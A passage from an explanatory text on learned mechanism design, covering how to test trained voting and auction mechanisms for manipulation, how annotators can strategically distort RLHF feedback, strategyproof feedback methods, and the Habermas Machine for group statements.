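where $D$ is the set of contributions in the latest data. On average, at most a tenth of the fund would then go to different players. Even a small change in the rules can cause a large change in behavior, as the car-sharing fee did, so the designer still needs a trial with people after each update. Balaguer and colleagues consider their method suitable only where it is safe to try unfinished mechanisms. Otherwise, they suggest restricting the possible rules in advance, for example by starting from a mechanism trained in simulation.

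The trial may show that the model is out of date. One sign is that it predicts the newest round less accurately than it predicts groups from earlier rounds that were left out of its training data. Another is that its predicted votes are wrong for one role or income level, even if the total is right. Other signs are that the simulated participants vary less than people do, or that a new version of the mechanism keeps winning simulated votes without winning human ones.

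Small trials can miss these signs. With 45 groups and 180 independent votes, chance can move the result by about 7 points in either direction, and by more if group members tend to vote alike. If a larger trial confirms the problem, the designer should collect more data under the current mechanism, give the oldest rounds less weight, and refit the model before changing the mechanism again.

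## Testing a learned mechanism for manipulation

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that under almost any rule that picks one of three or more options from people's rankings, a voter can sometimes get a result they prefer by submitting a dishonest ranking. Rules differ widely in how often this happens and how much the voter gains. A designer can measure both for a trained mechanism, along with what a manipulator would need to know and how many people would have to work together.

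### Measuring manipulability

Suppose five residents choose between A, B and C using the Borda count, which gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and none for third. Ties go to the option that comes first in the alphabet. Three residents rank the options A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A.

| Ballots | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| One of the three reports A, C, B | 6 | 6 | 3 | A |

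If the resident who lies values A at 1, B at 0.6 and C at 0, she raises her utility from 0.6 to 1. No ballot could get her more than her favorite option, so her regret is

$$\max_b u_i(b, v_{-i}) - u_i(v_i, v_{-i}) = 1 - 0.6 = 0.4.$$

The other two residents who prefer A could gain just as much by telling the same lie. The two who prefer B already have what they want, so average regret across the five is 0.24. If a coin toss settled ties instead, the lie would give her 0.8 on average and her regret would be 0.2.

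To find how often such a chance arises, the designer has to assume how likely each set of preferences is. If each resident were equally likely to have either of these two rankings, exactly three would prefer A in 10 of 32 cases. No other split lets a single resident gain by lying, so 31 percent of cases are open to manipulation. If the three residents valued B at 0.99, this share would be the same, but their regret would be only 0.01.

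The resident in the example knew how everyone else would vote. Suppose she knows only that B is one point ahead of the runner-up. If the runner-up is A, she gains 0.4 by lying. But if two of the other four residents rank the options B, C, A and two rank them C, B, A, the runner-up is C. Moving B to the bottom of her ballot then makes C win by 7 points to 6, and she loses 0.6. The lie is worth the risk only if she thinks A has more than a 60 percent chance of being second.

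Regret also doesn't measure manipulation by groups. B wins with 10 points to A's 8 when four residents rank the options A, B, C and three rank them B, C, A. No resident can get an option they prefer by changing only their own ranking, so everyone's regret is zero. But if two of A's supporters both move B to last place, A and B tie at 8 points and A wins the tie-break.

Finally, the designer should measure how much a lie harms everyone else. In the first example, the two residents who prefer B get their last choice instead of their first. If they also value their three choices at 1, 0.6 and 0, they lose 2 in total, while A's three supporters gain 1.2. Some people may also be better able to manipulate than others. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of school places in Boston, where some parents gamed the assignment system and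 others did not. A strategyproof system replaced it for reasons of fairness.

### Networks that learn to manipulate

In a small election, a voter who knows all the other ballots can easily find the best lie by checking every ballot they could cast. Real voters usually know less. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025) tested how much a single voter could gain from the kind of information a poll might provide.

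They trained more than 100,000 neural networks of 26 sizes to manipulate eight voting methods, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received one voter's utilities and one of six kinds of information:

- each candidate's number of first-place votes
- the order of the candidates by first-place votes
- the winner of every head-to-head contest
- the margin of every head-to-head contest
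- the order of those margins by size
- the winner or winners if everyone voted honestly

The network gave a probability to every possible ranking, of which there are 720 with six candidates, and submitted the likeliest one. It was free to submit the honest ranking. Holliday and colleagues measured the result as

$$\frac{\text{utility from the submitted ballot} - \text{utility from the honest ballot}}{\text{utility of the favorite} - \text{utility of the least favorite}},$$

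which can be negative if the lie backfires. For comparison, they calculated the average gain of an ideal manipulator who knows every ballot.

Even fairly small networks learned to manipulate the Borda count profitably from the head-to-head winners alone. *Instant runoff*, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those ballots to their next choice, resisted the networks much better. An ideal manipulator gained more under instant runoff than under some of the other methods, so its resistance was not due to a scarcity of profitable lies.

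The difference probably comes from what a voter has to know. With $n$ voters, a candidate's Borda score is

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_{b \ne a} \frac{n + \text{margin}(a,b)}{2},$$

so the head-to-head margins reveal every score exactly. A voter can then see which rival to rank last. Margins helped the networks substantially more than a list of head-to-head winners only under the Borda count and Black's method, which uses the Borda count when no candidate beats all the others.

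Manipulating instant runoff requires more detailed knowledge of the other voters' rankings. Suppose five voters rank the candidates A, B, C, three rank them B, A, C and three rank them C, B, A. B and C tie for last place, and the alphabetical rule eliminates C. B then beats A by 6 votes to 5. One of A's supporters can prevent this by ranking C first. B then drops out, B's votes transfer to A, and A beats C by 7 to 4. But if B's supporters had ranked C second, the same lie would have made C win by 7 to 4.

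To know whether the lie will work, the voter needs the first-place totals, which show who is about to drop out, and the head-to-head results, which show who would win the final round. Each network got only one of these. Instant runoff was still vulnerable to networks that knew only the honest winners, which achieved 30 to 40 percent of the ideal manipulator's gain. The same information was nearly useless or even harmful against two other methods, Minimax and Split Cycle.

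Minimax and Split Cycle were the least manipulable methods overall. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is the narrowest. Split Cycle ignores the narrowest victory in each majority cycle and elects whoever is then undefeated. Both always elect a candidate who beats all the others head-to-head, if there is one. When Holliday and colleagues placed voters and candidates at random on a two-dimensional map and had voters prefer nearby candidates, even the best networks could not profitably manipulate either method.

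Computational difficulty did not reliably prevent manipulation. Nanson's method repeatedly removes candidates with below-average Borda scores, and deciding whether a voter can get a chosen candidate elected under it is NP-hard when the number of candidates can grow. Networks still learned to profit from manipulating it under two of the three ways of generating voters. More candidates made the task harder for the networks, which achieved a smaller share of the ideal manipulator's gain as the number of candidates rose from three to six, even though that gain grew.

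In these experiments, one voter lied and the others were honest. Holliday and colleagues leave open what happens when several voters lie, and how much their lies would harm the group. The approach also becomes impractical beyond six candidates because the number of possible ballots grows quickly.

### When low measured regret misleads

A designer who trains an attacker and finds no profitable lie may have a poor attacker. In the Borda example, suppose voters can give fractional points, and a program searches for a lie by gradually adjusting an honest ballot in whatever direction raises the voter's utility. If the voter cuts B's points from 1 to 0.9, B still wins by 6.9 to 6, and the voter's utility doesn't change until B's points reach zero. Because no small change raises her utility, the search stops at the honest ballot and reports a regret of zero instead of 0.4.

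Auction networks usually have smoother outcomes, but a search can still stop at a small gain and miss a larger one, so designers start the search from many random bids. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* shows that researchers have used very different numbers of starting points, which led some to report far too little regret. The table covers auctions with three bidders and ten items, each worth between 0 and 1 to each bidder. ALGnet trains an auction against a network that searches for profitable misreports, and RegretFormer is an attention-based version of RegretNet.

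| Network | Starting points in the original search | Steps from each | Original regret | Regret in a stronger search | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 5.54 |
| ALGnet | 300 | 300 | 0.0016 | 0.0047 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 1 | 1,000 | 0.0052 | 0.3658 | 6.18 |

RegretFormer appeared to earn about 12 percent more than RegretNet while giving bidders little reason to lie. But a regret of 0.37 would give them good reason to lie, so the seller could not count on that revenue. The problem also arose in a small auction with two bidders and two items, where one version of RegretFormer had a reported regret of 0.00004 but the stronger search found 0.018.

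One check can expose a weak search cheaply. If $r_{ij}$ is the most that bidder $i$ could gain by changing only their bid for item $j$, then

$$r_i \ge \max_j r_{ij},$$

because a bidder who can change every bid can also choose to change just one. A program can find each $r_{ij}$ by trying 1,000 possible bids for that item. For ALGnet in the three-bidder auction, this gave a minimum of 0.0022. The original estimate was 0.0016, so the search must have missed even some lies about a single item.

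The stronger search starts from these single-item lies and from a bid that combines them all. In an auction with five bidders and ten items, it found as much regret in 1.2 hours as a search from 1,000 random starting points found in 217 hours. Against RegretFormer it also needed 240 randomized starting points, which suggests that a designer can't rely on the same search procedure for every network.

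Even a strong search for profitable lies gives only a lower bound on true regret, and this also applies when tracing incentives inside a network. Kong and colleagues identified 165 internal features that reliably changed an auction's results, then searched for profitable lies while varying the strength of each feature. Strengthening the feature significantly raised measured regret for 26 features and lowered it for 17. A designer could use this method to find the part of a network that rewards lying, but a weak search could point to the wrong part.

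### Certifying auction networks

A certificate replaces the search with an exact calculation. Curry and colleagues wrote a trained auction network as an integer program and solved it for the most profitable misreport. Most of the network consists of units that compute $y = \max(0, x)$. If $x$ is known to lie between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, a program can represent each unit with a yes/no variable $\delta$:

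$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge x, \quad y \le u\,\delta, \quad y \le x - l\,(1-\delta), \quad \delta \in \{0,1\}.$$

These conditions force $y$ to be 0 when $\delta = 0$ and to equal $x$ when $\delta = 1$. The solver can then rule out whole groups of misreports without trying each one.

This works only if every function in the network is made of straight segments, so Curry and colleagues had to replace the smooth functions that RegretNet uses to divide items and set payments. They also trained some networks so that more units stayed permanently on or off and needed no yes/no variable. With two bidders and two items, this training cut the average calculation time for the first bidder from 14 seconds to 6.

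The certificates showed that gradient searches had underestimated regret, finding on average between 53 and 84 percent of the certified amount, depending on the network. Average certified regret was at most about 0.02 in these small auctions, but a few cases reached about 0.1. In the largest auctions tested, which had up to three bidders and three items, computing a certificate took between 5 seconds and nearly 3 minutes on average.

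Each certificate covers one bidder and one particular set of true values. Checking 1,000 random sets reliably estimates typical regret but can't rule out much higher regret for other values. An and Du point out that incentive compatibility is hard to verify because it must hold across the whole continuous range of types, and that it may fail if participants' values come from a different distribution.

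Single-item auctions are easier to test, because suitable payments make honest bidding the best strategy if raising a bid never reduces the bidder's chance of winning. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* could therefore discard the payment network after training and evaluate only the allocation network. For one set of ten auctions, verification took 21 to 100 minutes. If such a check finds a violation, the designer can add it to the training data and train again, although none of the paper's RegretNet auctions needed this.

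A mechanism like the one trained for the investment game would be much harder to certify. A player's gain there depends on how three other people respond over ten rounds, so the integer program would also have to include a model of those people, and the certificate would be only as reliable as that model.

### Training against strategic voters

A designer can include liars in the training instead of looking for lies afterward. Li, Shah and Giusti (2026), in *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs*, trained two networks together. One picks a winner from voters' scores for the candidates and is trained to maximize welfare. The other takes voters' true utilities and chooses the scores that would benefit each voter most. On average, 20 percent of voters used this second network and the rest voted honestly.

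A mechanism trained this way may learn to resist only the strategic voters it was trained against. Li and colleagues tested for this by freezing the election network and training new strategic voters against it. They repeated the test with three levels of information and, at each level, nine combinations of voter data and welfare measure.

| What strategic voters know | Result against new strategic voters |
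|---|---|
| Their own utilities | Resilient in all nine combinations |
| Everyone's utilities | Resilient in six of nine |
| Who would win if everyone were honest | Not reliably resilient |

Welfare stayed high in the third case as long as the election network kept training alongside the strategic voters. A designer could imitate this by updating the rule after each election, but voters would then live under a rule that keeps changing in response to their behavior. The frozen test is a better guide to how a fixed rule will hold up, though its results depend on how well the new strategic voters learned to lie. Li and colleagues also lacked the computing power to fully explore other proportions of strategic voters.

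### Auditing a network against voting axioms

Training a network to imitate a rule with known good properties may not avoid these problems. Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2024), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, found that a network can copy a rule's winners accurately without inheriting its properties.

Researchers trained neural networks on elections decided by plurality voting, the Borda count or a third rule, then checked the networks against *axioms*, formal requirements that voting theorists use to judge rules. *Anonymity* requires that swapping voters not change the result, and *neutrality* requires that renaming the options change only the winner's name. All three voting rules always satisfy both axioms.

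One network matched plurality voting's winners in 95.4 percent of elections but satisfied neutrality in only 80.5 percent. In the other 19.5 percent, someone who controlled the numbering of the options could have changed the winner without changing anyone's vote. The test was strict because, to pass in any one of the 400 elections, the network had to give a consistent answer across 50 renamings of the options. If its errors had been scattered at random, it would have passed in only about 10 percent of elections.

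Adding training examples with the options renamed didn't reliably help more than adding the same number of new elections, but building neutrality into the network did. Hornischer and Terzopoulou ran a network on every possible renaming of the options, reversed the renaming in each answer and averaged the results, which guarantees neutrality. With five options, this means running the network 120 times.

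They also trained networks to satisfy axioms without copying any existing rule. The best of these networks satisfied five axioms 87.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 86.5 percent for the Borda count and 88.6 percent for Stable Voting, the best existing rule in the comparison. Strategyproofness was not one of the five, so a network could do well on this test and still let voters gain by misreporting their preferences.

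A network that imitates a strategyproof rule can also fail to be strategyproof itself. Ana, Ben and Carla's ideal maintenance fees were 20, 40 and 60, and setting the fee at the median left them no reason to lie. Suppose a network instead learns to add 95 percent of the median to 5 percent of the average. With honest reports it sets a fee of 40, the same as the median. But if Carla reports 100, the fee rises to about 40.7, which is closer to her ideal. A designer who compared the two rules only on these honest reports would not notice any difference.

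### A proposed test for vote-trained mechanisms

A mechanism trained to win votes in the investment game needs a somewhat different test, because players would manipulate it through their contributions instead of false reports. The following procedure is a proposal that adapts the methods above to this case:

1. Freeze the mechanism and the virtual participants.
2. Replace one virtual participant with a network trained to maximize its own earnings, and repeat this for each role and level of wealth.
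3. Replace one virtual participant with a network trained to win the other players' votes for a chosen mechanism. It plays under both mechanisms before the vote.
4. Compare each game with a matching game that has no attacker. Report the attacker's gain, the number of votes that changed and the cost to the other players.

If $u_j$ is player $j$'s earnings in the ordinary game and $u_j'$ their earnings when player $i$ is an attacker, the gain and the cost to others are

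$$G = u_i' - u_i, \qquad H = \sum_{j \ne i} (u_j - u_j').$$

The designer needs both $G$ and $H$ because a trained player may earn more simply by playing well. For example, under the libertarian rule, an attacker that learns to contribute everything has a positive $G$, but $H$ is zero if the others play as before.

The liberal egalitarian rule has a weakness. Suppose the head player has 10 coins, the three tail players have 4 each, and the tail players contribute everything.

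| Head player's contribution | Head player's earnings | Each tail player's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 0 | 10 | 6.4 |

By withholding all 10 coins, the head player gains 1.2 and costs the others 7.2 in a single round.

Withholding can also shift a vote toward a rival mechanism. Suppose each tail player would otherwise be equally likely to vote for this rule or the rival. If the head player withholds for one round under this rule, each tail player's payout falls from 2.2 to 1.6 times their endowment. Under the virtual participants' voting formula, each tail player is then about 70 percent likely to prefer the rival, which adds about 0.6 votes to the rival's expected total. When each vote adds 25 percentage points to a mechanism's chance of selection, the rival's chance rises by 15 points. A head player who prefers the rival gives up nothing by doing this, because withholding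 also earns them more in that round.

This known weakness can serve as a check on the attackers. If the network in step 2 doesn't learn to withhold against tail players who always contribute everything, its training is too weak to show that another mechanism is safe. The designer should also use many random starting points and networks of several sizes, and vary what the attackers can see. One attacker might see only its own payouts, while another sees everyone's contributions and the mechanism's exact formula. Training two attackers to work together would show whether the mechanism is vulnerable to small coalitions.

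The results should list each role separately, with both worst cases and averages. An average gain of 0.3 per round could mean that every player can gain a little or that only the head player can gain 1.2.

The other players in these tests are still virtual and may not respond to exploitation as people would. Real tail players might stop contributing after being exploited for one round, which would reduce the attacker's later earnings but could increase the damage to the group. The designer should therefore have someone try the most successful strategies in games with real people. If the strategies work there too, the designer can retrain the mechanism against them, then freeze it again and train new attackers from scratch.

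## Handling votes cast to shape the next mechanism

A ballot that makes honest voting the best strategy within one round may no longer do so once a program uses the votes to train the next mechanism. Each vote then affects both which mechanism the group gets now and what the program learns about its voters.

### A vote with two effects

Suppose Ana's group of four chooses between two mechanisms with the vote-share ballot, and she would earn 2 coins more under the first. An honest vote raises that mechanism's chance of being chosen by 25 percentage points, so it is worth 0.5 coins to her. Suppose the votes also train the next mechanism, and Ana will play ten rounds under it. If voting for the second mechanism would raise her later earnings by 0.1 coins a round, she would give up 0.5 coins now to gain 1 coin later, and lying would leave her 0.5 coins better off.

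In general, let $g$ be the value of an honest vote now, $\delta$ the amount by which a false vote raises the voter's later earnings per round, $T$ the number of later rounds and $q$ the probability that the voter takes part in them. Lying pays when

$$q\,T\,\delta > g.$$

With Ana's numbers, it pays if she has more than an even chance of returning.

Voters can sometimes get a better mechanism next time by voting against the one they prefer now. Suppose Carla's ideal maintenance fee is 60, and this year's options are 50 and 90. She prefers 50. But if a program treats each vote for the higher option as a sign that people want higher fees, and next year's fee would otherwise be 45, a vote for 90 moves it closer to 60.

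A shift of 0.1 coins is large for one vote. When thousands of people supply the training data, one vote might shift the next mechanism by only 0.002 coins a round, and Ana would give up 0.5 coins to gain 0.02. If 50 people in her position all voted falsely, the shift would be 0.1 coins a round, and each of them would gain more than they gave up. But each would do better still by voting honestly while the other 49 lied, so the plan depends on some loyalty among them.

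The outcome of the current vote must also matter to the voter. In the training rounds of HCMD-zero, both options were the same mechanism, so $g$ was zero. A participant who understood this and expected to return could have gained from even a tiny influence on later versions of the mechanism.

### Distorted behavior

A mechanism trained on people's play gives them a reason to change how they play, as well as how they vote. A head player might withhold coins during training so that the simulated head players also withhold unless the mechanism treats them generously. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants may try to sway a mechanism this way. They see "no direct parallel" in language models, but later research on human feedback has found a close one.

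People change their behavior when they know it will train a system. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* describes five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 participants each and stakes of $1 to $6. Participants altered their choices to teach the AI the habits they wanted it to have.

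Treiman, Ho and Kool found in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* that people would give up money to make an AI fairer. The inequality above doesn't include this motive. Someone who wants a mechanism to treat other people well may distort the training data even if $q$ is zero.

### Why human feedback works like a Borda count

The best-studied case is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common way of training chatbots. Annotators compare pairs of responses, in effect voting on how the next version will behave. A *reward model* learns from their choices to score responses, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to produce high-scoring ones.

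Let $\hat u(a)$ be the score of response $a$, and $p(a,b)$ the share of annotators who choose $a$ over $b$. The standard method predicts this share as $\sigma(\hat u(a) - \hat u(b))$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve from earlier sections, and picks the scores that minimize

$$-\sum_{a \ne b} p(a,b)\,\log \sigma\big(\hat u(a) - \hat u(b)\big).$$

The formula assumes that annotators share one set of preferences and differ only by chance. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when annotators actually disagree, the scores rank responses by Borda count. At the minimum, a small change in any score makes no difference to the loss, which requires

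$$\sum_{b \ne a} \sigma\big(\hat u(a) - \hat u(b)\big) = \sum_{b \ne a} p(a,b) \quad \text{for every response } a.$$

The sum on the right is how often $a$ wins across all its comparisons, which is its Borda count up to a change of scale. The sum on the left rises with $\hat u(a)$, because a higher score raises the predicted chance of beating every other response. The response with the most wins therefore gets the highest score. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a model that can assign any scores, and a small penalty on large scores so that a minimum always exists.

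Annotators have an incentive to lie because the Borda count has a known weakness to strategic voting. If five annotators rank the options as the five residents did in the earlier Borda election, B gets 7 wins to A's 6, and the reward model scores B highest. If two of A's supporters falsely choose C over B, B drops to 5 wins and A comes first.

Like other vote counts, the method also ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms the rest. They also prove that no method that uses only anonymous comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility.

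### When exaggeration pays

Pooled feedback is safer when a model chooses between two responses at random, using the learned probabilities, instead of always giving the higher-scoring one. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a model affects everyone's welfare exactly as if it drew a random annotator for each question and followed their answer. This is the same rule as the vote-share ballot. If all the other annotators choose the response they prefer, no annotator can gain by doing otherwise. The result requires that people's utilities be linear in known features of the responses, and that the training questions resemble those the model will face.

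Real annotators don't always pick the answer they prefer, so they can gain influence by exaggerating their preferences. Suppose Ana is one of four annotators and values short answers 1 unit more than long ones. Under the usual model of noisy choice, she picks the short answer 73 percent of the time. If she answers as though the difference were 3 units, she picks it 95 percent of the time and raises the trained model's chance of giving a short answer by about 5.5 percentage points. A bigger exaggeration always helps her more, so she has no best report.

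One remedy is to record only which side each annotator favors and settle each question by a rule under which extra support never makes a side less likely to win. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every such rule is strategyproof. However, these rules can't account for how strongly annotators feel. If nine annotators slightly prefer an answer that badly harms the tenth, a model that follows a randomly chosen annotator gives that answer 90 percent of the time. The same researchers show that the share of achievable welfare lost by ignoring strength of preference can come arbitrarily close to 100 percent.

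The loss was limited in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. It was smaller where majorities were larger on average. But some of the 2,387 people who compared chatbot responses would have been better off with a model that answered at random. Researchers had already recorded these choices, so the figures measure the loss from using an honest rule, not how often annotators lie.

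### What a guarantee of honesty costs

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who care about how the finished model behaves. The paper considers a method that fits each annotator's preferences separately, then picks the behavior with the greatest total utility. In its simplest example, one response has 0.5 units of detail and 0.5 of warmth, and another has 0.75 of detail and no warmth (the feature names are added here for illustration). The first annotator values only detail and the second only warmth, each at a utility of 1 per unit.

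With honest reports, the first response wins 1 to 0.75. If the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as the second likes it, their reports on warmth cancel out and the second response wins 0.75 to 0.5. The first annotator's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to zero. A similar lie works against a method that maximizes the utility of the worst-off annotator.

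A single liar can do far more damage by pretending to care about something nobody values. Suppose ten annotators value accuracy at 0.1 per unit, an eleventh values humor at 1 per unit, and nobody values emoji.

| Response | Accuracy | Humor | Emoji | True total utility | Total if the eleventh claims to value only emoji, at 1 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.1 | 0.995 |

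The lie makes B win, so the eleventh annotator gains 0.1 and the other ten lose everything they would have had. The less humor B contains, the worse the outcome, so Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that one strategic annotator can ruin the result almost completely.

With $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method can also do $k$ times worse than the best possible behavior. The proof treats each possible response as a candidate in an election. Each annotator values their favorite at 1, their second choice at just under 1 and everything else at almost nothing. If the method is strategyproof, so is the election, and by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem it must either have a dictator or be limited to two candidates.

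A dictator's favorite response may be worth almost nothing to everyone else, while the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favorite. With $k$ annotators, total welfare is then about 1 when it could have been about $k$. A method that can only choose between two fixed responses does even worse when everyone dislikes both. Randomizing doesn't help, because Gibbard's later theorem allows only mixtures of these two kinds of rule. So with ten annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than a tenth of the achievable welfare.

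### The pessimistic median

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the cases that the method has to handle. They assume that utilities are linear in $d$ known features, and that the model can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, extends the median rule for single-peaked preferences to many features. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of preferences that makes an annotator's answers most probable. The algorithm has five steps:

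1. Estimate each annotator's weights $\hat\theta_i$, one per feature, from that annotator's $n$ comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, draw a region $C_i$ that very probably contains the weights behind the reported answers. Its width shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$.
3. Pick one set of weights from each region and take the median for each feature. Repeat for every possible combination to get a set of medians $\mathcal{C}$.
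4. Score each possible behavior $\pi$ of the model by the lowest value it has under any of these medians.
5. Choose the behavior with the highest score.

If $z(\pi)$ lists the average amount of each feature in the model's responses, the last two steps amount to

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{\theta \in \mathcal{C}} \; \theta \cdot z(\pi).$$

The proof that annotators gain little by lying starts with the case in which they report their weights directly. Because the model can set each feature independently, it maximizes every feature whose median weight is positive and minimizes every feature whose median weight is negative. If Ana likes warmth and its median is positive, she already has what she wants. If the median is negative despite her honest report, no other report from her can make it positive. The same reasoning applies to every feature, so she can't gain overall by lying.

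If the algorithm knows Ana's weights but has only estimates of the others', the same argument applies whichever weights it picks from the others' regions, so honesty is still best.

The guarantee weakens in the last case, when the algorithm has to estimate Ana's weights too. If she likes warmth only slightly, chance errors in her answers could make her seem to dislike it, and she might exaggerate to prevent that. Her gain from any lie is, with high probability, at most

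$$\text{constant} \times \kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\delta$ is now the chance that the bound fails and $\kappa_i$ is larger when her comparisons reveal little about some of the ways the model could behave. Four times as many comparisons roughly halve the limit. Exaggeration of this kind does no harm to the welfare guarantee, because it makes the direction of her preference clearer.

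All of this assumes that features are independent. If the only options are the two earlier responses, which differ in detail and warmth, an annotator can gain by misreporting. Suppose three annotators value detail at 1, 0.6 and 0.6, and warmth at 0.4, 1 and 0. The medians are 0.6 for detail and 0.4 for warmth, so the warmer response wins by 0.5 to 0.45. The first annotator values that response at 0.7 and the more detailed one at 0.75. By claiming not to care about warmth, this annotator lowers the median for warmth to zero, and the more detailed response wins. Real chatbots face many such trade-offs, for instance between brevity and completeness.

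The algorithm's welfare guarantee has a further gap. With honest annotators, its shortfall from the best possible average utility is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the data cover the best behavior. The first part shrinks as annotators join only if the median approaches the average. Kleine Buening and colleagues state this for a broad class of distributions, but it fails for lopsided ones. If 80 percent of people value a feature at −1 and 20 percent at 9, the average is 1 and the median stays at −1 however many people take part. This is the problem of the low-income students again. The second part grows with $k$, so doubling the number of annotators requires about four times as many comparisons from each to keep it the same size.

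### Lies and careless answers

Recent studies have found many unreliable answers in annotation data, but such answers need not be strategic. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without holding any real opinion, or make one up on the spot. In two datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of what was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. Fujisawa et al. (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, found substantial noise in a widely used Anthropic comparison dataset. Removing the answers their method identified as mislabeled improved the trained models.

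Filters like these are a weak defense against strategic voting. An annotator who always pretends to dislike warmth is consistent, so removing inconsistent annotators would give that annotator more influence. Removing every liar would not fix all the problems with feedback either, since honest annotators can still teach a model to flatter them.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Effect on the incentive to lie | Main cost |
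|---|---|---|
| New voters in each round | Voters never live under what they train | More recruiting, and reliable identity checks |
| Separate groups for training and use | The same, for everyone affected | Those affected have no say during training |
| Limits on each person's influence | Less to gain from one false vote | Honest votes count for less too |
| Differential privacy | A proven limit on the gain | Random errors, especially in small groups |
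| Payments | Can outweigh the gain | Money, and sometimes pressure to conform |
| Medians or votes without intensity | No gain from exaggerating, under some conditions | Strong minority preferences count for little |

In the emoji example, a cap on the size of reports would not have stopped the liar, whose report was no larger than an honest report about humor would have been. Rescaling every report to the same size would have worked, because the ten annotators who value accuracy would then outweigh the liar by 9.9 to 0.995. But rescaling would also give someone who barely cares about the outcome as much influence as someone who cares a great deal.

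*Differential privacy* limits each person's influence by adding randomness. Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar applied it to mechanism design in 2007. A procedure satisfies it at level $\varepsilon$ if changing one person's data never multiplies the probability of any result by more than $e^{\varepsilon}$. If Ana can earn between 0 and 100 coins under the next mechanism, a false vote gains her at most $100(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)$ coins there. At $\varepsilon = 0.004$ that is about 0.4 coins, less than the 0.5 that an honest vote is worth to her now, so she does best by voting honestly.

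McSherry and Talwar's method can achieve this by choosing each option with a probability proportional to $e^{\varepsilon \times \text{votes}/2}$. If 1,000 people split 60 to 40 between two mechanisms, it picks the more popular one only 60 percent of the time. With 10,000 people and the same split, that rises to 98 percent. The protection weakens when a group of people lie together. It also weakens when a program reuses old votes, because the values of $\varepsilon$ add up.

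Payments can work without randomness. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes several kinds, including versions of the Clarke–Groves charge and schemes that compare people's answers with one another. The simplest comparison scheme pays annotators when they agree, but it measures approval poorly because it can reward lying. If 70 percent of people prefer A and the reward is one coin for matching a random person, someone who prefers B expects 0.7 coins for lying and 0.3 for being honest. Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* instead rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, so someone with a minority opinion can still earn a reward for it.

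A payment must also outweigh whatever the person stands to gain from influencing the model, and that gain may be hard to estimate. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that contracts and performance tests are infeasible when the feedback comes from anonymous users. It proposes showing users responses from a stronger and a weaker model and checking which they prefer. This can identify careless users, but strategic users could pass the test and still lie about the topics they want to influence.

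Using new voters in each round is simpler, and the investment game experiments did this by barring people from taking part twice. Voters then have nothing to gain personally from steering the next mechanism, though a low-income voter may still lie to help other low-income people. A designer can reduce the harm by training the mechanism with one group and then letting the people who will live under it choose between the finished mechanism and their current one. If nobody trains on that final vote, it is an ordinary choice between two options, so honest voting is again a dominant strategy.

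## Selecting statements that people with different views endorse

Sometimes a group has to choose a text, such as a policy statement or a correction to a misleading post. Nobody can list every possible text on a ballot, so a person or program has to write the candidates. Often a program also has to predict who would endorse them. Three systems select texts with different goals: the Habermas Machine looks for one statement that a whole group will accept, generative social choice looks for a set of statements that represents everyone, and Community Notes looks for notes that people on opposing sides find helpful.

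### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system of language models that writes group statements on political questions. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. A round takes about 15 minutes:

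1. About five people each write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes 16 candidate statements based on these opinions.
3. A second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The program combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule, the Schulze method, and keeps the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements.
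5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the Schulze method picks the group's winner.
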